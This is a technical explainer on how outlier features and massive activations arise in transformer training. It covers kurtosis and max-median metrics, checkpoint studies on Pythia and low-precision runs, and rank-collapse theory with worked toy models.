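# Signal propagation, rank collapse and the training dynamics that produce outlier features in transformers

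## What are outlier features, signal propagation and rank collapse?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. At the start of training, the numbers in a list are broadly similar in size. Later in training, in most of the transformers that researchers have examined, a few positions in the list hold values many times larger than the rest on a large share of the tokens. These positions are called outlier features.

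One explanation for outlier features starts with how similar the lists of numbers for different tokens become as they pass through the layers. Signal propagation theory studies this similarity. Its worst case is rank collapse, in which the network represents every token the same way. Connecting signal propagation to outlier features requires some notation and a look at the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training.

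### Inside a transformer block

Suppose a layer handles n tokens and describes each with a list of d numbers. Stacking the lists gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Each row represents one token, and each column holds one coordinate across all tokens. Papers also call a column a feature, neuron, channel or dimension. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024), a central study of the subject, uses d = 768 in its default model.

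Every layer has two sub-blocks. The attention sub-block moves information between tokens. In a language model that predicts the next token, it computes, for each token, weights over that token and the earlier ones, and outputs a weighted average of their transformed vectors. The feed-forward sub-block applies the same small network to each token's vector separately. Each sub-block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

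Normalisation layers keep the sizes in check. The two common versions act on one row x at a time:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}x_j^2}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d numbers in that row, ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and γ and β are learned vectors. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm, a substitute that needs less computation, and got comparable results without subtracting the mean. The division scales the whole row by the same factor, so under RMSNorm a coordinate fifty times the size of its neighbours stays fifty times their size unless γ shrinks it.

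Designers can put the normalisation in either of two places. With F standing for a sub-block:

$$\text{Post-Norm: } X' = \mathrm{Norm}(X+F(X)),\qquad \text{Pre-Norm: } X' = X+F(\mathrm{Norm}(X))$$

The original transformer used Post-Norm. Pre-Norm is now standard because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), exploding gradients make Post-Norm training unstable. In a Pre-Norm network, nothing rescales the residual stream itself, so the stream is the sum of the first input and everything the sub-blocks have added since. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large value added by one sub-block therefore stays in the stream until a later sub-block adds its negative. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that even before any training, the scale of the hidden states grows linearly with depth under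 Pre-Norm but stays constant under Post-Norm.

### One large column, or one large cell

An outlier feature is a coordinate whose typical magnitude across tokens is much larger than that of the other coordinates in the same layer. A massive activation is an individual huge value that occurs on only a few tokens. The matrices below use invented numbers for four tokens with four coordinates each. Matrix A has an outlier feature in its third column, and matrix B has a massive activation in the same column.

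| Token | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 900 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 9.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 0.27 | 0.44 | 9.03 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 450 | 0.43 |

The bottom row shows a limit of scores based only on column sizes. The third column stands out in both matrices, so any such score will flag both, and telling them apart requires looking at the rows.

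Real models contain both massive activations and outlier features. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest was about 2,622 against a median of 0.2. They found at most four massive values among the some 40,000 in a layer, all on the first token or the first full stop or line break. They then searched the same model for outlier features, using thresholds from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of token positions. Ten coordinates qualified, and none of them held massive activations. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, 25 qualified, again with no overlap.

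Not all papers distinguish the terms. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as a few channels with exceptionally large magnitudes, which would fit matrix A as well as B. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. Dettmers and colleagues chose 6 because treating everything above it separately was enough to restore their compressed models' performance. Kurtosis, which He and colleagues use instead, needs no cut-off and measures how unequal the column sizes are with a single number.

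### Similar tokens and lost rank

Most of the theory uses two square matrices built from X. The n by n matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of each pair of tokens, and the d by d matrix XᵀX contains the inner product of each pair of coordinates. The j-th diagonal entry of XᵀX is the sum of squares down column j, so outlier features appear as oversized diagonal entries. Signal propagation theory studies how XXᵀ changes from layer to layer. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are the squared lengths of the token vectors. Dividing an off-diagonal entry by the lengths of its two token vectors gives their cosine similarity, or token correlation, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Signal propagation is poor when these correlations are high.

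Rank collapse is the extreme case of poor signal propagation, in which every row of X is a positive multiple of a single vector. The cosine between any two rows is then 1, and X has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that networks built from attention alone converge to this state extremely fast with depth, because each layer averages rows that earlier layers have already averaged. They also proved that the skip connections that create the residual stream can prevent it. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that at rank collapse the gradients of the weights that control attention vanish at the start of training, so those weights barely learn.

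Rank collapse can occur without outlier features. If every token were the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), X would have rank one, but no coordinate would be larger than the others. Explaining why shared content gathers in a few columns is a separate, harder problem.

Ordinary rank is a poor gauge of how near a layer has come to collapse, since a trace of noise is enough to restore full rank. Effective rank replaces it with a soft count, and there are several formulas. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, take the singular values of the matrix (its strengths along successive perpendicular directions), divide them by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

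$$\mathrm{erank}(X)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

This is the exponential of an entropy. It equals 1 when one direction has everything, and equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. The participation ratio uses the squared singular values instead, which are the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so either matrix gives the same answer. Some authors put the λ's into the entropy formula instead of the singular values, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the resulting effective rank. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.06, the entropy formula with the λ's gives 1.18, and Roy and Vetterli's original definition gives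 2.21. Effective ranks from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which formula each used.

Subtracting the average token first matters even more. This average, the mean bias, is the part of the activations that all tokens share. The uncentred spectrum mostly reflects this shared part, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) observes for text embeddings. Matrix A has a participation ratio of 1.01 before the mean is subtracted and 2.08 after, out of a possible 3, so its tokens do differ from one another, but the large shared column hides this. Matrix B has an uncentred participation ratio of 1.00, yet the average cosine between its tokens is only 0.13, against 0.99 in A. One enormous cell can therefore reduce effective rank to its minimum even in a layer where the tokens are not alike.

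### Adam and its separate step sizes

Outlier features develop during training, so the optimiser is a natural suspect. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the loss by one global learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps two running averages for every weight: M, of its gradient, and V, of its squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update for a weight matrix W is

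$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\epsilon}$$

with the square root and the division done entry by entry. The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Take two weights whose gradients hold steady at 100 and at 0.01. Gradient descent would move the first ten thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about η.

He and colleagues call such a method diagonal because, when all the weights are written as one vector, their individual step sizes form a matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal. AdaFactor, a variant that needs less memory, is also diagonal. Diagonal methods depend on the choice of axes, so Adam takes a different path if the same network is described in rotated coordinates, whereas gradient descent does not. Outlier features also depend on the axes, because rotating the columns of X can spread one large column over hundreds of others without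 changing any inner product between tokens. Rotated optimisers such as SOAP and Shampoo are a useful comparison because they adapt their step sizes along axes computed from the gradients.

### One large value in an eight-bit block

Quantisation means storing or computing numbers with few bits to save memory and time. A common eight-bit scheme maps a block of numbers onto the whole numbers from −127 to 127 by dividing each by the largest magnitude in the block, multiplying by 127 and rounding. The values 0.2, −0.5 and 0.8 become 32, −79 and 127, with little loss of precision. If the block also contains 60, they become 0, −1 and 2, and converting back turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 0.94.

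Giving each token its own scale does not help much, since an outlier feature appears in nearly every token's row. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.45 to 19.08 under the plain scheme and to 16.49 with one scale per row. Keeping just the outlier columns in 16 bits, along with finer scaling for the rest, brought it back to 12.45. Massive activations can also exceed the range of the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Google's Gemma-3 models went past 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit format float16, and became infinities.

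### The first reports

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found outlier features while testing how much of a network can be deleted. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, and flagged coordinates where both γ and β of each layer's final LayerNorm were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two of the 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Setting γ and β to zero at both coordinates in all twelve layers changed 48 parameters and raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to a random pair of coordinates gave a loss of 2.31.

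The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found what they named rogue dimensions by studying cosine similarity. Linguists had been using this measure to test which words a model treats as related, and were finding that nearly all words came out similar. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average similarity. In the last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged −0.08. Similarly, deleting the third column of Matrix A lowers its average cosine from 0.99 to −0.15. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to read meaning from a network's internal coordinates, because a measure that seems to summarise hundreds of them may reflect only one.

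In their ablations, the coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. This seems to conflict with the ablations on BERT, but they zeroed a coordinate in one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed theirs in every layer, which is a much harsher intervention. Dettmers and colleagues then studied larger models. At 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Across their models, there were never more than seven outlier coordinates, and zeroing them raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for zeroing random coordinates.

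The ablations are evidence that a finished transformer has come to depend on its outliers, but not that transformers need them in general. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier coordinates after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a particular task), the score on a sentence-similarity test dropped by 44 points. When they disabled the same coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. Four passes over a small dataset were enough for the model to compensate for the missing coordinates, at least on those tasks. He and colleagues raise the open question of whether outlier features are an accident of how people choose to build and train transformers, or whether training needs them to reach its best performance.

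## How is the emergence of outliers followed during training, and when do they appear?

A newly initialised transformer has no outlier features, so researchers find out when they appear by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They run each checkpoint on the same text and summarise every layer's activation matrix in one or two numbers. He and colleagues use kurtosis and the max-median ratio.

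### Kurtosis and the max-median ratio

Kurtosis starts from the root-mean-square size of each column of X, taken over the n tokens:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}X_{\alpha j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j}s_j^4}{\big(\frac1d\sum_{j}s_j^2\big)^2}$$

The fourth power gives large columns far more weight than small ones. The denominator removes the overall scale, since multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10,000. Growth shared by all columns, as when a Pre-Norm residual stream grows with depth, therefore leaves kurtosis unchanged. Kurtosis is 1 when all the columns are the same size, and approaches its maximum, d, when one column is far larger than the others.

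The max-median ratio works along the rows. For each token, one divides the largest absolute coordinate by the median absolute coordinate, and then averages over tokens:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(X)=\frac1n\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\max_j|X_{\alpha j}|}{\mathrm{median}_j|X_{\alpha j}|}$$

This ratio also ignores the overall scale and has a minimum of 1, but it has no maximum.

Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates, one of which has size a on every token while the rest have size 1. Then

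$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{768\,(a^4+767)}{(a^2+767)^2},\qquad \mathrm{MMR}=a$$

The table gives values for this case, for six outliers of the same size, and for one outlier in a wider layer.

| Outlier size a | Max-median ratio | Kurtosis, one outlier, d = 768 | Kurtosis, six outliers, d = 768 | Kurtosis, one outlier, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 224 | 98 | 134 |
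| 100 | 100 | 662 | 125 | 2,062 |

Kurtosis rises little while an outlier is small and saturates once it is very large. With 768 coordinates, one that is three times the size of the others gives a kurtosis of only 1.08, and beyond 100 times their size, kurtosis is already close to its maximum of 768. Kurtosis also depends on the number of outliers. If k equally large columns dominate the rest, it tends to d/k, where d is the number of coordinates, so six huge outliers give at most about 128, while a single one can give up to 768. A falling kurtosis can therefore mean that more coordinates have become outliers, even if the first one has not shrunk. Because the maximum is d, kurtosis values from models of different widths are not on the same scale.

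The ceiling can also be used to check published figures. He and colleagues write that peak kurtosis in their 130-million-parameter models was over four orders of magnitude above its starting value. The rise was evidently large, but those models have 768 coordinates, so kurtosis as defined here cannot have risen by more than a factor of 768, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

### Several measures called kurtosis

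Other papers also track kurtosis, but they often define it differently. For a matrix of independent draws from a normal distribution, which has no outlier features, He and colleagues' version gives about 1, because all the columns have nearly the same size. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) applies the formula to the raw entries of each token separately, after subtracting their mean, which gives about 3 for normal data. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, also compute kurtosis per token but don't subtract the mean, and their version should also give about 3. The formula they print divides by the variance of the squared entries, which would make the score fall as outliers grow, so it is probably a misprint.

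Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, measure excess kurtosis over all the entries of a matrix, or of a 16-by-16 block within it. They subtract the mean from the entries and then subtract 3 from the kurtosis, so normally distributed data score 0. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, sum the fourth powers instead of averaging them, so the score grows with the number of entries. A kurtosis of 3 can therefore mean no outliers in one paper and a coordinate nearly ten times the size of its 4,095 neighbours in another.

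The choice of method can reverse a comparison between two layers. One example is a layer with 128 tokens and 768 coordinates, where every entry is 1 or −1 except for a single massive activation of 1,000. The mean square of its column is about 7,813, so the column has a size of 88, and He and colleagues' kurtosis comes to 637. Scoring each token separately without subtracting the mean, and then averaging, gives only 7.0, because 127 of the 128 rows score exactly 1. If the layer instead has one coordinate of size 30 on every token, both methods give 224, which is well below 637 but far above 7.0.

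The max-median ratio is 8.8 for the massive activation and 30 for the outlier feature, which matches the token-by-token ranking. A layer with very high kurtosis but a modest max-median ratio likely contains a few cells with huge values, and needs a closer look before anyone reports an outlier feature.

### Early appearance in public checkpoints

Much of the evidence on timing comes from Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group, published 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000, including extra ones from the first 512 steps. He et al. measured kurtosis across Pythia checkpoints and found that outlier features develop during training. The most extreme values rarely occur in the final layers.

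The max-median curves for the same models correlate strongly with the kurtosis curves. This is some evidence that the kurtosis does not come only from a few massive activations, but it isn't decisive, because a massive activation raises both measures, though by very different amounts.

Nrusimha and colleagues trained a Pre-Norm model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and ran its checkpoints on a fixed sample of 500,000 tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its average absolute value was more than six times the average over all coordinates. Outliers appeared early in training and quickly became numerous. Their share of all coordinates then fell gradually and levelled off.

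Most of these outliers were in the inputs to weight matrices that read from the residual stream, such as the matrices at the start of each attention sub-block. The input to the second matrix of the feed-forward sub-block, which comes from inside the sub-block, had far fewer. The attention output matrix in the first layer was an exception, with many outliers in its input. Nrusimha and colleagues found the same general pattern in two models with around 7 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 7B, although the outliers in OLMo took longer to develop.

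The matrices that read from the residual stream receive it after LayerNorm, which helps separate outlier features from massive activations. Before the learned scaling, LayerNorm limits any entry to about √d times the typical size in its row, so a huge value on one token in thousands adds little to a column's average. The large averages in Pythia-6.9B must therefore come mostly from coordinates that are large on many tokens.

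Nrusimha and colleagues also plotted the values of three coordinates. The ordinary coordinate's values formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, while the two outliers had averages far from zero. The third column of matrix A is an exaggerated example of such an outlier. Much of the size of a coordinate like this is mean bias. Three coordinates are a small sample, but the observation fits an explanation that starts from similarity between tokens.

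Earlier work on BERT used a different method and also found that outliers emerge during training. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT model with eight layers and 512 coordinates, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The LayerNorm weights of the outlier coordinate began to drift from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss began to fall. Their model developed one outlier coordinate, while the published version of the same design had two.

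*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) tracked two outliers by removing them at successive checkpoints and measuring how much performance on a language task dropped. One outlier became important early in training and the other only much later. Early emergence is common, but outliers in the same network can appear at different times.

### Curves for massive activations

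Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, fitted equations to the growth of the largest activations in Pythia. At each checkpoint they ran ten text sequences through the model and divided the largest activation in each layer by the layer's median. This ratio tracks massive activations because it uses the single largest value in a layer, whereas He and colleagues' ratio averages over tokens. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion.

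They described the ratio at training step t with a curve that has five adjustable parameters:

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x}\log x+K,\qquad x=\gamma t+t_0$$

The logarithm makes the curve grow quickly at first and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually pulls it back towards a steady level, K. The curve peaks where λx log x = 1. If λ or γ is small, the peak comes after training ends, so the curve only rises during training.

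Both shapes occur in Pythia. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio usually peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. In the middle layers, which have the largest ratios, it keeps rising roughly logarithmically until training ends. The equation fits well, with an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers. But Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted its five parameters separately for each layer, and they leave open why the ratio follows this form.

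The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even while the largest activation shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a small model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps. In one layer, the ratio climbed throughout training, to about 400. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the median shrank faster. This could also happen with the max-median ratio that He and colleagues use, since it too has a median in its denominator. Plotting the raw maximum and the median next to the ratio would show whether the activation is growing.

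### Larger runs in eight and four bits

Outliers are worth tracking in low-precision training because large values can make a run fail. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, including a conventional Pre-Norm model and one that used FOG, an architecture they designed to limit outliers in FP8 (an eight-bit floating-point format). They measured kurtosis at the output of each block and at two places inside it, one of which was the queries, keys and values (the transformed token vectors from which attention computes its weights and outputs).

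In the FOG model, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values grew sublinearly with the number of tokens, at times only logarithmically. At some of the measured places, it was orders of magnitude lower than in the conventional model. The team later extended the run to 420 billion tokens, with no sign of divergence. This is one of the longest records of outlier growth, but the architecture was built to prevent outliers, so the slow growth may not be typical.

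They also show a run that failed. The kurtosis of its queries, keys and values departed from the usual slow growth after about 3 billion tokens. The size of the gradient began to spike consistently at about 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. In hindsight, the change in kurtosis was a warning about 12 billion tokens before the loss diverged. To use it in advance, engineers would also need to know how often healthy runs show a similar departure and at what kurtosis to stop a run, and a single failed run isn't enough to determine either.

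An architecture that looks safe for most of training can also develop damaging outliers late, when the training schedule changes. In another experiment, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a network with no normalisation on its residual stream or at the sub-blocks' inputs. It remained stable until the learning rate began its final decline, about 42 billion tokens in, and then diverged. During that decline, kurtosis was much higher in the later layers.

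Dong and colleagues tracked which coordinates hold the large values during training in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format. They compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses ordinary attention, with GLA-1.3B, which uses a simplified form called gated linear attention. Early on, between about steps 400 and 5,400, large values appeared briefly in one coordinate and then in another. This unsettled period was long, since step 5,400 comes after about 22 billion tokens at the paper's batch size of about 4 million tokens. By step 15,000, the large values had settled in a small, fixed set of coordinates.

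Activation kurtosis was erratic early in these runs, with repeated spikes in Qwen3 and fewer but sharper ones in GLA. The largest magnitudes often peaked near the start, then declined or levelled off. This differs from the slow growth in the FOG runs. A single early checkpoint could therefore be misleading, because a coordinate that is large at step 1,000 may be ordinary by the end of training.

Dong and colleagues also found that outliers tend to accumulate in the deepest layers, particularly the last four, whereas He and colleagues rarely saw their most extreme kurtosis there. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups measured different things. Dong and colleagues measured the inputs to many matrices, and part of their evidence is raw magnitude, which can grow with depth even if no column stands out. He and colleagues measured relative column sizes in the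 residual stream. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real without both measures on the same model.

An outlier can also appear almost instantly. In *MXNorm*, McLean, Prince and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens with a substitute for RMSNorm that requires less computation. It estimates the size of each token's vector from the largest value in each block of coordinates, which eight-bit conversion already finds. In the version that took a plain average of these maxima, one coordinate exploded across all tokens at the step where the first loss spike began. Training continued, but the final loss was 2.175, compared with 2.132 for ordinary RMSNorm. A version that averaged the squares of the maxima reached 2.126.

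McLean and colleagues call the outlier a proximate cause of the spike. The two occur in the same step, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish which caused the other. They investigated further using a 250-million-parameter model that reproduced the spikes. The size estimates stayed accurate until just before the spike, so a bad estimate probably didn't cause it. But the failing method allowed normalised values as large as 133, compared with 32 for RMSNorm and 17 for the successful version. They concluded that this looser limit destabilised training, because larger normalised values lead to larger weight updates.

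### What sets the timing?

In nearly all these records, outliers begin to form early, layers differ, and the curves can fall as well as rise. Kurtosis also both rose and fell in He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter run. It is hard to say more exactly when outliers appear, partly because the papers use training steps of different sizes. A step processes 4,096 tokens in He and colleagues' default setting and about a thousand times as many in the NVFP4 runs.

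The onset also depends on the measure, so two teams could date it differently in the same run. In a layer with 1,920 coordinates, the width of Nrusimha and colleagues' model, a single coordinate just over six times the size of the others would meet their definition of an outlier. But it would raise He and colleagues' kurtosis only to about 1.6, which is easy to miss on a plot that runs into the hundreds.

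Architecture alone does not seem to determine the timing. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tried to predict the five parameters of their curve from features such as depth, width and the number of attention heads. Their best model predicted the final level K fairly well on held-out layers, with an R² of 0.85. They could barely predict γ, which stretches or compresses the curve in time; the best R² was 0.06. All the layers came from nine models of one family, whose dimensions mostly grow together, so even the result for K may not carry over to other designs.

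Random initialisation influences which coordinates become large. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and the key token's three largest coordinates did not overlap between runs. In the run they followed most closely, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the token's squared length kept growing long after that, from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

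Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, affects when activations stop growing. McClendon and colleagues continued training their 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. In separate runs, stronger weight decay made the largest activation peak earlier and at a lower value, roughly in proportion to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of the decay. Without weight decay, the largest activation did not peak within the 40,000 steps.

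Because these are controlled interventions, they are stronger evidence about timing than any fitted curve. But they concern the peak rather than the onset, and they cover only massive activations on a single token in a small model. These experiments did not test whether coordinates that are large on most tokens follow the same timetable.

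## Why do token representations become alike with depth?

Tokens usually grow more alike from layer to layer, even in an untrained transformer. The main cause is attention, which replaces each token with a weighted average of tokens. Suppose two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each give 70% of their attention to themselves and 30% to each other. They become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.72. A second round with the same weights raises it to 0.95. Each round multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.4 and leaves their average unchanged.

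Attention also multiplies the averaged tokens by a matrix of value weights. This matrix can rotate and stretch them, but it is the same for every token, so it can't separate tokens that have become identical.

### Attention without skip connections

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong and colleagues worked out how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers, with no skip connections and no feed-forward layers. From every row of X, they subtract the single vector that fits all the rows best. Let r be the size of what is left, so that r = 0 means the tokens are identical. For a layer with one attention head (one set of attention weights), they proved that

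$$r_{\text{new}}\le c\,r^3,\qquad c=\frac{4w}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where w is a limit on the size of the layer's weights and d_k is the number of coordinates in each query and key. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then to 0.002, and then to less than 0.00000001. Halving r at every layer would only have brought it to 0.0625. After L layers, the exponent on the starting value is 3 to the power L, which is why the paper calls the loss of rank doubly exponential.

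The cube comes from the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its weights, so the part that all tokens share largely cancels when we compare the weights of different tokens. The remaining term is a product of two token differences, so the attention weights differ from token to token by about r². Each output is a weighted average of tokens that differ by about r, so the outputs differ by about r³. As tokens become similar, their attention weights do too, which speeds up the mixing.

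The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough, but collapse was more widespread in experiments. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token representations converged rapidly in both the untrained and trained models. The untrained models provide the better test, because removing skip connections from a trained model gives its layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

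Their proof also requires every token to attend to every other, but in most language models a causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) shows that collapse still occurs if at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens, as the first token can in a causal model. The rate it guarantees is exponential in depth, slower than the doubly exponential one. This rate is slower still if tokens attend only to their neighbours or concentrate their attention on a few tokens.

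### A toy model with skip connections

A skip connection gives the input a route to the output that avoids all the averaging. Dong and colleagues' proof that this can prevent collapse relies on particular choices of weights. The simplest choice sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention does nothing. The proof doesn't show what happens with ordinary random weights.

A toy model gives a more useful answer. Suppose every token has squared length q and every pair of tokens has inner product p, so the token correlation is ρ = p/q. Each token attends equally to all the others and itself. In a long sequence, the parts in which the tokens differ mostly cancel in the average, leaving a vector with a squared length of about p. Random value weights turn this average into a vector of about the same length in a new direction, nearly perpendicular to the stream. Each token then receives the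 same vector, multiplied by a branch scale β:

$$q'=q+\beta^2p,\qquad p'=p+\beta^2p$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that q − p doesn't change. Dividing p′ by q′ − p′ then gives

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'}=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With β = 1, each layer doubles the ratio. A correlation of 0.10 rises to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.78 over five layers, and reaches 0.998 after twelve. In this model, the differences between tokens keep their full size, whereas pure attention shrinks them. The tokens become alike because the part they share, the mean bias, keeps growing.

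If β² = 1/L, where L is the number of layers, the whole network multiplies the ratio by (1 + 1/L)^L. This factor is always less than e (about 2.718), so a correlation that starts at 0.10 ends no higher than about 0.23, however deep the network is.

The recursion follows from two lemmas by Noci and colleagues, who assumed uniform attention and linear feed-forward layers. They proved that the token correlation tends to 1 with depth for any fixed non-zero β. If β² shrinks in proportion to 1/L, the correlation stays below 1 unless the tokens start out identical. Ordinary skip connections therefore delay collapse, while depth-dependent scaling prevents it. Uniform attention is an idealisation, but their simulations with around 512 coordinates agreed closely with the theory. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) notes that tokens repeat in text, and this repetition provides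 the initial similarity the process needs.

Scaling down the branches may have a drawback. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied networks of feed-forward blocks at initialisation. It measured Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, without removing a mean, for the matrix that describes how each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate. This matrix is a gradient, not the activation matrix X, but skip connections protect its rank in a similar way, by carrying the gradient around the branches that lose rank. With β² = 1/L, the initial rank did not depend on depth.

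However, with small branches, most of the gradient bypasses most of the blocks, and the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that in small trained models, routes through only one attention layer were over 80% accurate on a memorisation task, while long routes did little better than guessing. Many leading models keep β = 1, and Everett suggests that the stronger branches may help their performance.

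### What normalisation, dropout and feed-forward layers change

Dividing a token by its own size doesn't change its direction, so normalisation affects token correlation mainly by changing how large each branch is relative to the stream. In the toy model, Post-Norm resets the stream to the same size after every layer, so each branch has as much influence as the last and the ratio still doubles. Under Pre-Norm, the stream keeps growing while the branches receive inputs of fixed size. Each new contribution is smaller relative to the stream, and the correlation approaches 1 more slowly.

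The table shows the token correlation in the toy model when the stream begins at unit size. The row for dropout uses no normalisation.

| Setting | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, Post-Norm or no normalisation | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| β = 1, Pre-Norm | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
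| β = 1, 10% dropout | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| β² = 1/12, no normalisation | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Noci and colleagues also found that Pre-Norm seemed to slow the rise in correlation when they did not scale the branches. This could matter for training. In Everett's experiment, the gradient rank collapsed in deep Post-Norm networks with large initial weights. Where the rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a simple image-classification test, dropped towards chance. The Pre-Norm networks kept a moderate rank and trained at every depth and weight scale tested.

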